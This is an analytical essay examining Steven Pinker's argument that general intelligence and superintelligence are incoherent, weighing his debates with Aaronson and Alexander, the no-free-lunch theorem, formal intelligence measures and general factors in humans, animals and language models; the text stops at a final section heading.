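# Steven Pinker's argument against general intelligence and superintelligence

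## Pinker's argument and how it has been stated since 2018

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University who works on language, visual cognition and social relations. General readers know him for books such as *The Language Instinct*, *How the Mind Works* and *Enlightenment Now*.

Since 2018 Pinker has argued that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each useful for some problems and useless for others. He concludes that no single method will ever solve every problem, and that an all-powerful "superintelligence" is an incoherent idea. In his view, much of the talk about advanced artificial intelligence mistakenly treats intelligence as a single power that animals have a little of, people have more of, and a future machine could have vastly more of. If he is right, much of the worry about machines that outthink humanity is unfounded. His main opponents in print have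 been the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in 2022, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in 2026.

### The view of mind behind the argument

Pinker accepts the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is information processing, which brains carry out and other physical systems could too. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, breaks the theory into three parts. Knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that stand in systematic relations to states of the world. Reasoning consists of physical operations that transform those patterns while preserving the relations. Purpose consists of control, in which a system compares its current state with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does in a simple way.

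Pinker does not think that thought requires a soul or a special property of neurons, so he accepts that a machine could think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepted that people could in principle build a machine that matches or even surpasses the human mind. He did not expect this to happen, because he thought nobody would have a lasting economic reason to do it. He pointed out that inventing the car did not involve duplicating the horse, and that a device that drives or predicts epidemics does not need to attract a mate. His 2015 acceptance of the possibility is relevant to the later texts, where the word "incoherent" can sound like a denial that machines could ever match people.

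Pinker set out the other half of the view in *How the Mind Works* (1997), where he described the mind as a set of specialised computational organs, or modules, which natural selection shaped to solve the problems of a foraging life, such as seeing objects, finding food, reading other people's intentions and choosing mates. Each module is effective because it makes assumptions about its own subject. In vision, for example, the image on the retina is flat, and infinitely many arrangements of objects could have produced it, so no procedure can recover the scene from the image alone. The visual system gets an answer by assuming things that are usually true of the world, such as that matter is cohesive and that surfaces are mostly of one colour. Those assumptions would not help with a different kind of problem, such as working out whether a neighbour is lying.

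A person might agree that thinking is computation and still believe that one learning procedure, given enough experience, accounts for most of it. Pinker's case against general intelligence therefore also depends on the claim that the mind is made of modules, which psychologists dispute more than the computational theory.

### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most people who use the term mean an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute statement that warns of human extinction from AI, describes the leading companies' goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". The standard here is a human being, who forgets things and makes mistakes.

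Writers on superintelligence usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Later definitions are similar. Bensinger and colleagues describe AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) describes systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.

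All of these definitions compare a machine with people, and none requires it to know everything or solve every problem. In chess, for example, the best programs beat every human player but are still far from having solved the game.

In 2018 Pinker associated AGI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence", and in 2022 he wrote of a mystical power, including clairvoyance, to solve any problem. It is much easier to show that nothing could meet this absolute standard than to show that nothing could surpass people across the board. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between the absolute and comparative standards. Pinker has a separate objection to the comparative standard. He says that defining AGI as "smarter than humans in every way" is circular until somebody explains what "smarter" means.

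### The wording from 2018 to 2023

The argument first appeared in its present form in *Enlightenment Now*. *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from the book for Popular Science, describes two fallacies that Pinker finds in stories of machine takeover. One is confusing intelligence with motivation. Pinker argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the human taste for dominance comes from natural selection rather than from intelligence. A reader can accept either this argument or the one about general intelligence without accepting the other.

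Pinker argues that it is a fallacy to think of intelligence as a boundless continuum of potency, a miraculous elixir that can attain any goal. He says this leads people to ask nonsensical questions, such as when an AI will exceed human-level intelligence. He describes intelligence instead as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that hold knowledge of how to pursue various goals in various domains. People have gadgets for finding food, winning friends and bringing up children. A computer may have a gadget for recognising faces but none for charming a mate, and it may have one for simulating the climate, which no person can do.

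Pinker expects many gadgets rather than one because he thinks different problems need different kinds of knowledge, and that knowledge is slow to get. He contrasts any real intelligence with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A real intelligence has to learn about objects and people one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them against reality. A faster processor would not remove the need for these tests, and neither would reading the whole internet, because even a very large body of data is finite and there is no limit to what one could know.

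He added that, as far as he knew, nobody was then trying to build an AGI, because it would be commercially dubious and because "the concept is barely coherent". He described existing AI systems as idiot savants. A photo-captioning program, for example, described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program would fail if the scoring rules changed slightly. The *Possible Minds* chapter repeats the gadgets passage almost word for word.

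Pinker stated the argument more exactly in June 2022. Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were then debating "scaling", the practice of improving an AI model by giving it more parameters, data and computation. They disagreed about whether larger successors to GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model, would stop making its mistakes. Pinker, Aaronson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter joined in by email. Aaronson (2022) reports in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Pinker wrote up his thoughts and asked whether "either of the Scotts" would like to publish them. Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, published them with a reply, which Pinker answered.

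In his essay, Pinker separates a question about people (do humans think and speak the way GPT-3 does?) from a question about engineering (will scaling lead to AGI?). He calls the engineering question ill-conceived because he considers "general intelligence" meaningless. He exempts *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ scores, which he regards as a real measure but not a mechanism. He says that no logician has ever set out what a generally intelligent system ought to do, and that Alan Turing replaced the problem of defining intelligence with the problem of fooling an observer. Pinker then gives his own definition and concludes from it that there will be no "wonder algorithm", just better and better gadgets. He also repeats his commercial point from 2015, saying that nobody choosing an autonomous vehicle cares whether it would also make a good baby-sitter.

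A month later the writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g*, if it is real, could not keep rising past the human maximum. Pinker answered that "superintelligence" is "incoherent". Aaronson published this answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, along with another reply. Pinker said that he was not quibbling over meaning. He argued that anyone can define superintelligence, just like a miracle or a perpetual motion machine, and might even recognise one, but that this does not make it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". When Aaronson objected to this use of the word, Pinker rephrased his claim, saying that superintelligence, like Superman's superpowers, "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world" and is a projection of the imagination.

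In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that AGI is an incoherent idea, like a "general machine." He said that existing devices exceed humans in some challenges and not in others, and that this will probably always be the case.

### The 2026 exchange

The argument resurfaced on September 20, 2026, when Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts about people who fear AI, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He compared the challenge to a duel in which he chose to fire into the ground, because he considers formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way of finding the truth. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous.

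The letter also restates his arguments, the first of which is about intelligence. Alexander (2026) quotes the passage in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* to answer it. Pinker says that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and ends in a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argues instead that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems but not others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited because only observation and experiment can supply it.

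Alexander's reply came out on October 6. On November 23 Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which lists intelligence first among its subjects. It opens with "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The essay evidently keeps the old contrast, since Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the form of a referee's report, gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Four days after the essay appeared, Shermer (2026) hosted Pinker on a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, whose announced topics included the meaning of "superintelligence".

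### What stayed fixed and what shifted

Pinker's positive account of intelligence has hardly changed in eight years. He argues that intelligence is a mechanism or a set of mechanisms, that each mechanism suits some problems, and that knowledge comes from contact with the world, only as fast as events there unfold.

What he denies has changed more. In 2018 he called AGI barely coherent. In June 2022 he called general intelligence meaningless, in July he called superintelligence incoherent because nothing physical could realise it, and in 2023 he returned to AGI and called it incoherent. These charges differ because a meaningless phrase cannot be true or false of anything, whereas "perpetual motion machine" has a clear meaning but describes something physics rules out. The 2026 passage that Alexander quotes uses none of these words and makes a more modest claim, that every system will be good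 at some problems and bad at others. But the passage is a short summary of old arguments, so its wording may be milder because he was condensing them, not because he had changed his mind.

Later events have contradicted Pinker's remarks about existing machines more than the rest of his argument. In 2018 he knew of no project to build an AGI, but by 2025 Bensinger and colleagues called it the stated goal of the world's leading AI companies. In his *Possible Minds* chapter, he wrote that AI systems were restricted to problems that need no stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning. In 2026, as Alexander points out, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But Pinker's argument never depended entirely on such remarks, so the conceptual part needs to be tested separately. In June 2022 he wrote that he doubted each larger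 GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, and that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI, "whatever that is".

### The argument step by step

The June 2022 essay has the fullest statement. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself, so goals must come from outside the system.
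3. No physical system knows all the laws and facts of the world it inhabits.
4. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
5. So there will be no omnipotent superintelligence, only better and better gadgets.

Step 1 defines intelligence. Pinker takes "use information" to mean performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities, and "attain a goal" to mean striking the best balance among several competing goals. In 2015 and 2018 he defined intelligence a little differently, as the ability to deploy *novel* means to attain a goal. The later definition drops the novelty and adds the environment. Pinker does not comment on the change, and it may be only a matter of phrasing. But dropping "novel means" suits his argument, because the phrase suggests a flexible ability that carries over from one problem to the next.

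Step 2 is mostly philosophical and goes back to David Hume, who held that reason alone does not tell anyone what to want. Pinker adds the factual claim that human goals came from natural selection. Little of the dispute is about this step, and Bostrom's own case for worry includes a similar premise, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Step 3 is empirical, and nobody in these exchanges denies it. It rules out Laplace's demon but leaves open how much a system that isn't omniscient could know.

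The argument's problems start at step 4, which can mean two things. It may mean only that whether an act counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the setting, which follows from the definition. A basketball strategy, for example, can be smart for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. Or step 4 may mean that every goal and environment needs its own mechanism, with its own stock of knowledge. This does not follow from steps 1 to 3, because they allow for a single mechanism that takes its goal as an input and learns about whatever environment it is in. Whether such a mechanism could work well on many kinds of problem is an empirical question. Pinker argues that it could not, based on the modular view of the mind and the record of AI engineering, but neither is among the premises.

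If "superintelligence" means an omniscient and omnipotent problem-solver, step 3 alone rules it out, and step 5 does not need step 4. If it means what Bostrom means, step 3 does not rule it out, because people are not omniscient either, and a machine could be ignorant of most things and still be better than people at nearly everything they do. Step 5 would then depend entirely on the stronger reading of step 4. The same is true for AGI, which Pinker rules out in the same sentence. AGI requires only the range of abilities that a person already has, so the case against it depends on whether that range takes one mechanism or a great many.

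## Whether one method can solve many kinds of problem

Pinker illustrates step 4 with basketball in his 2022 essay on Aaronson's blog, where he points out that a strategy can be smart under NBA rules and stupid under college rules. The team wants to win in both cases, and only the environment differs. On the strong reading of step 4, every goal and environment needs its own mechanism, so if a change of rules can ruin a good basketball strategy, a method that works for basketball has little chance of also working for protein chemistry.

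The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had already stated a similar idea as a law in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015): a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He reasoned that because a brain is tiny compared with the universe it has to deal with, it relies on shortcuts that discard nearly all the detail. A shortcut that keeps what matters for reading a face, for example, may discard what matters for predicting where a stone will land. Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm to discover, and that intelligence will not simply appear once computers have enough transistors. In his view, it grows when evolution or engineers combine many "idiot savants", each with its own subject.

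### The no-free-lunch theorem

Others who share Pinker's conclusion also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. According to the theorem, every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A search method here is any rule for choosing which candidate solution to test next, as long as it never tests the same one twice.

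A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a problem has three candidate solutions (left, middle and right), each of which either works (1) or fails (0). That makes eight possible problems, one of which has no solution. For the other seven, the table gives the number of tries a searcher needs to find a 1.

| Left | Middle | Right | Tries, starting from the left | Tries, starting from the right |
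| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 11, so each order takes 11/7 tries on average, or about 1.57. Any other order gives the same total. The first candidate tested always works in four of the seven problems. The second works in two of the remaining three, and the last problem takes three tries: 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. Choosing the next candidate only after seeing a failure doesn't help, because the other two are still equally likely to work.

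If the world contains only problems whose values never fall from left to right, three of the seven remain: 001, 011 and 111. A searcher who starts from the right always succeeds on the first try, while one who starts from the left needs two tries on average. Starting from the right has no such advantage over the full set of seven, so a method can be general over a structured world without being universal.

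The theorem also gives no special support to gadgets. Averaged over all possible problems, the human visual system does no better than guessing. People do learn to see, so the problems they actually meet must have some structure. Pinker's definition of intelligence also relies on the world having regularities.

A defender of step 4 can reply that the world may have a different structure in each domain, but a single method can handle more than one structure. In a mirror-image world, where values never rise from left to right, it is better to start from the left. A method that works in both worlds starts from the right until that fails, then goes to the left, and starts from the left from then on. However many problems it meets in either world, it wastes at most one try. It does need a built-in assumption that it is in one of these two worlds, and over all seven problems its average is back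 to 11/7 tries. How far a real method can get this way depends on how much structure the domains share and how easily the method can discover the rest, and the theorem doesn't cover either.

### Strategies and the systems that produce them

In a comment under Aaronson's first post, Andrew Gauthier similarly argued that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces strategies. A basketball strategy for the NBA may fail under college rules, but the same player can work out a good strategy for each, and can also drive a car, empty a dishwasher and look after a child. Gauthier said the relevant environment for general intelligence is the whole world, though he accepted that performance will vary from one part of it to another.

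I think this is the best short answer to the basketball example, so far as the example concerns mechanisms.

The example shows that nobody can call a plan smart without knowing the goal and the rules, but not that a player needs a different brain for each set of rules.

Gauthier also argued that narrow tasks often need broad knowledge. A machine trained only to empty dishwashers will do well until a cat jumps onto the counter, a child stands in the way or the sprinklers go off. If Gauthier is right, engineers have a reason to want machines with broad knowledge even when the customer wants only one job done, as in Pinker's baby-sitter example.

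The computer scientist François Chollet gave another version of Pinker's argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Nick Nolan, commenting under Aaronson's second post, summarised it as the claim that intelligence is situational and that a problem-solving algorithm makes sense only with respect to a specific problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a reply to Chollet the same year. Its main point also applies to Pinker's version. Beavers evolved to build dams and bees evolved to build hives, but people build dams, hives and spacecraft without having evolved to build any of them.

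Nolan answered this kind of point by saying that people are optimised for picking berries, avoiding predators and living in small groups, and slow down when they leave those tasks. People are slow at long division, but they can still do it. A better objection is that building a spacecraft takes thousands of specialists and centuries of recorded knowledge. Still, unlike a beaver, any of those specialists could have trained for a different profession.

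In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker proposed that a foraging mind came to do science because people reuse mental machinery for space, objects and force to think about abstract subjects, and combine simple ideas into an unlimited number of complex ones. This explanation keeps the modules and doesn't require a wonder algorithm, but with it Pinker concedes most of what Yudkowsky needs. A set of modules that people can redirect to rocketry or tax law is general in the ordinary sense that it can achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.

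### A formal model of general intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a measure of what they called universal intelligence. They described it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This was an account of what a generally intelligent system ought to do, though Pinker wrote fifteen years later that no logician had ever set one out.

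This is remarkably close to Pinker's own "ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A post quoted in the blog entry *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) traces Pinker's wording, almost verbatim, to the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The blog's writer adds that such a definition makes intelligence a relation between a device and its surroundings. Pinker went from there to step 4. Legg and Hutter started from nearly the same place and added up an agent's results across the environments:

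Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward defines the goal, so the goal comes from outside the agent, as in Pinker's step 2.
- E is the set of all computable environments, those that a computer program could simulate.
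- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The no-free-lunch result depends on counting every problem equally, so it doesn't apply to this measure, and an agent that looks for simple patterns can outscore one that doesn't.

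Hutter had also described AIXI, the agent that would get the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the comments under Aaronson's first post, John Lawrence Aspden offered AIXI as a counterexample to Pinker. He admitted that no computer could run it and that it does not model itself as part of the world, but he expected computable approximations to do well.

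The measure has two serious limits. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. It also depends on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but K is in the exponent, so a shift of 20 bits multiplies a weight by about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that someone could choose a language in which the shortest program describes a world that punishes every action except sitting still. That world would then dominate the sum, and an agent that does nothing would score close to the maximum.

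Pinker's claim about logicians is wrong as stated, because Legg and Hutter defined a general standard without circularity or magic. But their model also gives him some support. The only agent that is ideal by this standard is physically impossible, as Pinker says an omnipotent problem-solver would be. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a machine anyone could build would score well across very different environments.

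### The general-purpose computer

In 2022, a year before Pinker compared AGI to a "general machine", Aaronson answered a similar comparison. He imagined a 19th-century sceptic who hears that a future device will let people talk to friends, play music, read books, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what could be gained by bundling such different abilities into one machine, as if a single "superpower" lay behind them all. The machine now exists, and a single principle does lie behind its abilities, which is that a universal computer can carry out any procedure that someone writes as a program.

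Pinker replied that people forget how hard even one task can be. Driving has simple goals and only three degrees of freedom in its output, he argued, yet years of heavy investment had not solved it, and what progress there was had come from engineering specific to driving. Aaronson thought the 19th-century sceptic could have said the same about computers, and would have been right if he meant it as practical advice to people starting a century of work, and wrong only if he thought he had shown the device to be incoherent.

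The comparison with a computer counts against the claim that a general machine is incoherent, but it is weaker evidence that general intelligence is possible, because a computer gets its range from separate programs. The music player cannot keep a calendar, and for most of the computer's history people had to write each program themselves. Pinker could fairly describe a laptop as a general machine for running gadgets. Rao makes a related objection in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, arguing that a universal machine is general relative to computability, a clean mathematical notion, and that it is invalid to treat this as the generality of intelligence. Running any program is a different ability from finding the program that a new problem needs. Machine learning has narrowed this gap, since a training procedure produces the program from data, but the fact that one computer can run all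 the resulting programs does not show that one training procedure can produce them for most domains.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general and universal intelligence

The same gap appears in a public dispute from December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because people lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

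Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that in practice, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that minds evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

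In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, its finite time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each.

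LeCun's side is right that Hassabis's argument depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory". An architecture may be able to represent the answer to a problem and still have no practical way of learning it. But the argument from resources is only about universality. Nobody needs an AI that can handle infinitely many tasks, and a system can reuse what it learns across tasks with a common structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out an AI that meets the more useful standard the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested in a comment on Aaronson's first post in 2022. He wrote that a "useful general intelligence" would be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely.

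LeCun also supports Pinker less than he first appears to. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They expect it to need many kinds of model working together, and they reject a single best architecture. This is close to Pinker's picture of how intelligence works, but the system they hope to build would be far more capable than he expects any machine to be.

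### One model and the gadgets inside it

In 2022 Pinker listed a language translator, a protein-folding predictor and a baby-sitter among the separate devices it would make sense to build. But Alexander points out that the AIs that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without anyone specifically trying to train those other skills. This counts against the strong reading of step 4 as a claim about engineering, since nobody had to design a separate device for writing sonnets. It also counts against Tooby's prediction that adding more of the same hardware would not be enough.

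The breadth of language models is weaker evidence about how they would perform in new environments. The text they learn from already contains translations, sonnets and political analysis, so some of their breadth comes from that of human writing. Pinker could say that this text supplies the knowledge, gathered one domain at a time, that he always said a real intelligence would need. Chollet later defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that is a better guide here than a count of the skills it already has.

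The range of a model's behaviour also doesn't show how it works inside. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes authors who think this doesn't matter, because people judge one another's general intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside anyone's head. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a system is general, but it can't establish whether the system uses one mechanism or thousands.

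Goldfeder and colleagues think that different kinds of problem often need different methods. Some large models send each input to a small subset of their parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues treat this routing as an admission that specialisation works better than using every parameter for everything. They expect a specialised system to beat a general one at protein folding, for example, unless the general system develops a specialist of its own. Routing fits Pinker's view better than a single uniform mechanism would, but the parts need not be gadgets in his sense, because the division of work is learned in training and may not match subjects such as law or chess.

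Tooby saw that a set of specialized programs also needs a way to tell which program will help with which problem, and common formats for exchanging information. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* counts a system as generally intelligent if it can reach many kinds of goal in varied settings, and denies that a single capacity is behind this. If one training procedure can produce both the specialized programs and the coordination between them, the result is general in that sense. Pinker's description of the mechanism could then be correct without giving any reason to think that the machine will remain unable to do a particular kind of work.

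## Whether intelligence can be measured as a single quantity

Pinker sees intelligence as a set of gadgets, which implies that there is no single quantity an animal, a person or a machine can have more of. But he also defends IQ tests, which give each person a single number, and he accepts *g*, the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do well or badly on many different mental tests at once. In 2022 Sarah Constantin asked how these views fit together, and why *g* should lose its meaning above the highest human scores. She meant a level well past anyone who has lived, not godlike infinity. Aaronson, who relayed the question, added that Shane Legg had discussed it at length in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

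Pinker answered that *g* is "completely irrelevant to AI". In his view, it describes differences among people, within the restricted human range, and probably reflects the brain's overall fitness, such as the speed of its neurons and the amount of tissue. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars, or the total score in a pentathlon. Cars with powerful engines often have better sound systems too, and good swimmers are on average better at fencing and shooting, but these correlations don't explain how an engine or a body works. He also pointed out that in the 1970s a few lines of code could already beat anyone at some parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but that this brought the programs no closer to curing cancer.

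The 1970s programs are Pinker's best evidence. Memory for digits correlates with many other abilities among people but correlated with none among those programs, so a correlation that is strong in one population can be absent in another.

Pinker's other comparison, from a month earlier, supports his argument less well. He wrote that *g* is like horsepower, a meaningful variable that does not explain how cars move. But engineers extrapolated horsepower far beyond the first cars without treating it as an explanation of how they move. A quantity can be worth extrapolating if the things it summarises keep rising together, and only tests of minds unlike ours can show whether that happens in them.

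### How a general factor arises

Suppose a psychologist gives ten tests to a large group and finds that every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, which is modest. Put the tests on a common scale, so that each has a variance of 1 and the total is 10. The first principal component is the weighted combination of tests that captures the largest possible share of that total. In this case all ten tests get the same weight, and the share is:

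(1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 37%

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, the first principal component carries (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 37% of the variance, and the other nine carry 7% each. If the tests were unrelated, each component would carry 10%. Pinker is right that anyone can extract a first component from a set of correlated scores, but its size is a fact about the people who took the tests. In human test batteries it typically carries 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same method to AI models.

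In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a factor of this size doesn't need a single cause. If the brain has 1,000 small independent elements, each strong or weak by chance, and every test draws on 300 of them at random, any two tests will share about 90 elements and their scores will correlate at about 90/300, or 0.3. That gives the same correlations as before and the same 37%, although no element affects every test.

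In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a science book, for example, and picks up more words from it. With only two abilities, each one settles at its own natural limit (K) plus a fraction (m) of the other's level:

x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

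If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). A boost of only 15% (m = 0.15) gives a correlation of 0.29.

Both models fit Pinker's view, since they allow a robust *g* in a mind made entirely of gadgets. But they weaken the inference that *g* cannot be extrapolated because it is not a mechanism. In Thomson's model, anything that strengthens most of the elements raises every score. In the mutualism model, an improvement in one ability spreads to the others. Either kind of mind could therefore improve in all its abilities without having a master part.

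### Alexander's appeal to common sense and to animals

Scott Alexander's October 2026 reply starts from a simpler idea than *g*, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. Alexander writes that one can quibble over the word "intelligent", but everybody knows what it means. He says GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophically dubious than this.

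Alexander then argues that general factors are not unique to humans, citing two animal studies in particular. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland published an analysis of 62 primate species. They counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use, innovation and learning from others, and corrected for how much attention each species had received. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single component accounted for most of the variation. Alexander describes the study accurately, though counts of reports measure intelligence only indirectly.

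The other study, by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, is weaker evidence. They gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species, including birds. In one test, the animal had to reach food through the open end of a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for it. Species with larger brains did better. But two tests of self-control can't establish a general factor, so Alexander overstates the evidence when he writes that all of these studies confirmed one. Better evidence comes from research on a single species. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 38% of the variance in how mice performed on five learning tests.

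None of this settles much about machines, because mice and primates share ancestors and are built from similar neurons.

Alexander's main argument also has a gap. GPT-6 may beat GPT-3 at nearly everything, which is enough to rank the two, but that doesn't put humans on the same scale, because a model can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. The argument doesn't need a single scale, though. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people domain by domain, and anyone can check that without combining the results into one score. So even if Pinker is right that intelligence is not a single quantity, a machine could still come to surpass people at each thing they do.

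Alexander's argument does require that no important ability level off below human level. He says there is no compelling argument for expecting progress to stop at any particular point, such as just short of human level. That is a fair answer to someone who predicts a halt, but it isn't evidence that every ability will reach human level.

### General factors in language models

In 2022, Pinker asked, "What is the IQ of GPT-3, or DALL-E, or AlphaGo?" and answered that the question makes no sense. He is still right about AlphaGo, which plays Go and can't read a test question. But several groups have since done the equivalent calculation for language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of IQ subtests and models in place of people.

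In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a stronger general factor than psychologists find in humans. According to Krakauer, the factor explained about 66% of the variance. The share of variation in total scores that came from the general factor was 0.94, compared with the mid to high 0.80s for people. Ilić and Gignac still declined to call it artificial general intelligence, because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human battery and true AGI should also show up in spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, in which one factor explained 75% of the variance. The researchers attribute this partly to flaws in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure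 the same thing.

In Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Some of that is because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still explained 77%. So a model that is better at mathematics than its release date would suggest is usually better at programming too.

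Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. But the three groups contain only eight, seven and four models, and he accepts that the last is too small to confirm anything.

His other sign of specialisation is that, with the general factor removed, the remaining correlations between benchmarks average −0.24. The average would be about −0.25 whatever the models were like, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights and what is left of a model's five scores must therefore add up to about zero. The pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at +0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at +0.53,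 so there do seem to be narrower groups of abilities beneath the general one.

A general factor in language models may arise simply because the models learn from overlapping text, most have similar designs, and their makers try to raise all the well-known scores at once. The factor would then be much like Pinker's car rating, in which a higher price buys both a better engine and a better sound system. Even so, such a rating can be extrapolated as long as more money, data and research keep improving every part. Pinker thought extrapolating such a score was an exercise in fantasy, but it has been a fairly good guide for language models since 2022.

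### A scale without a natural unit

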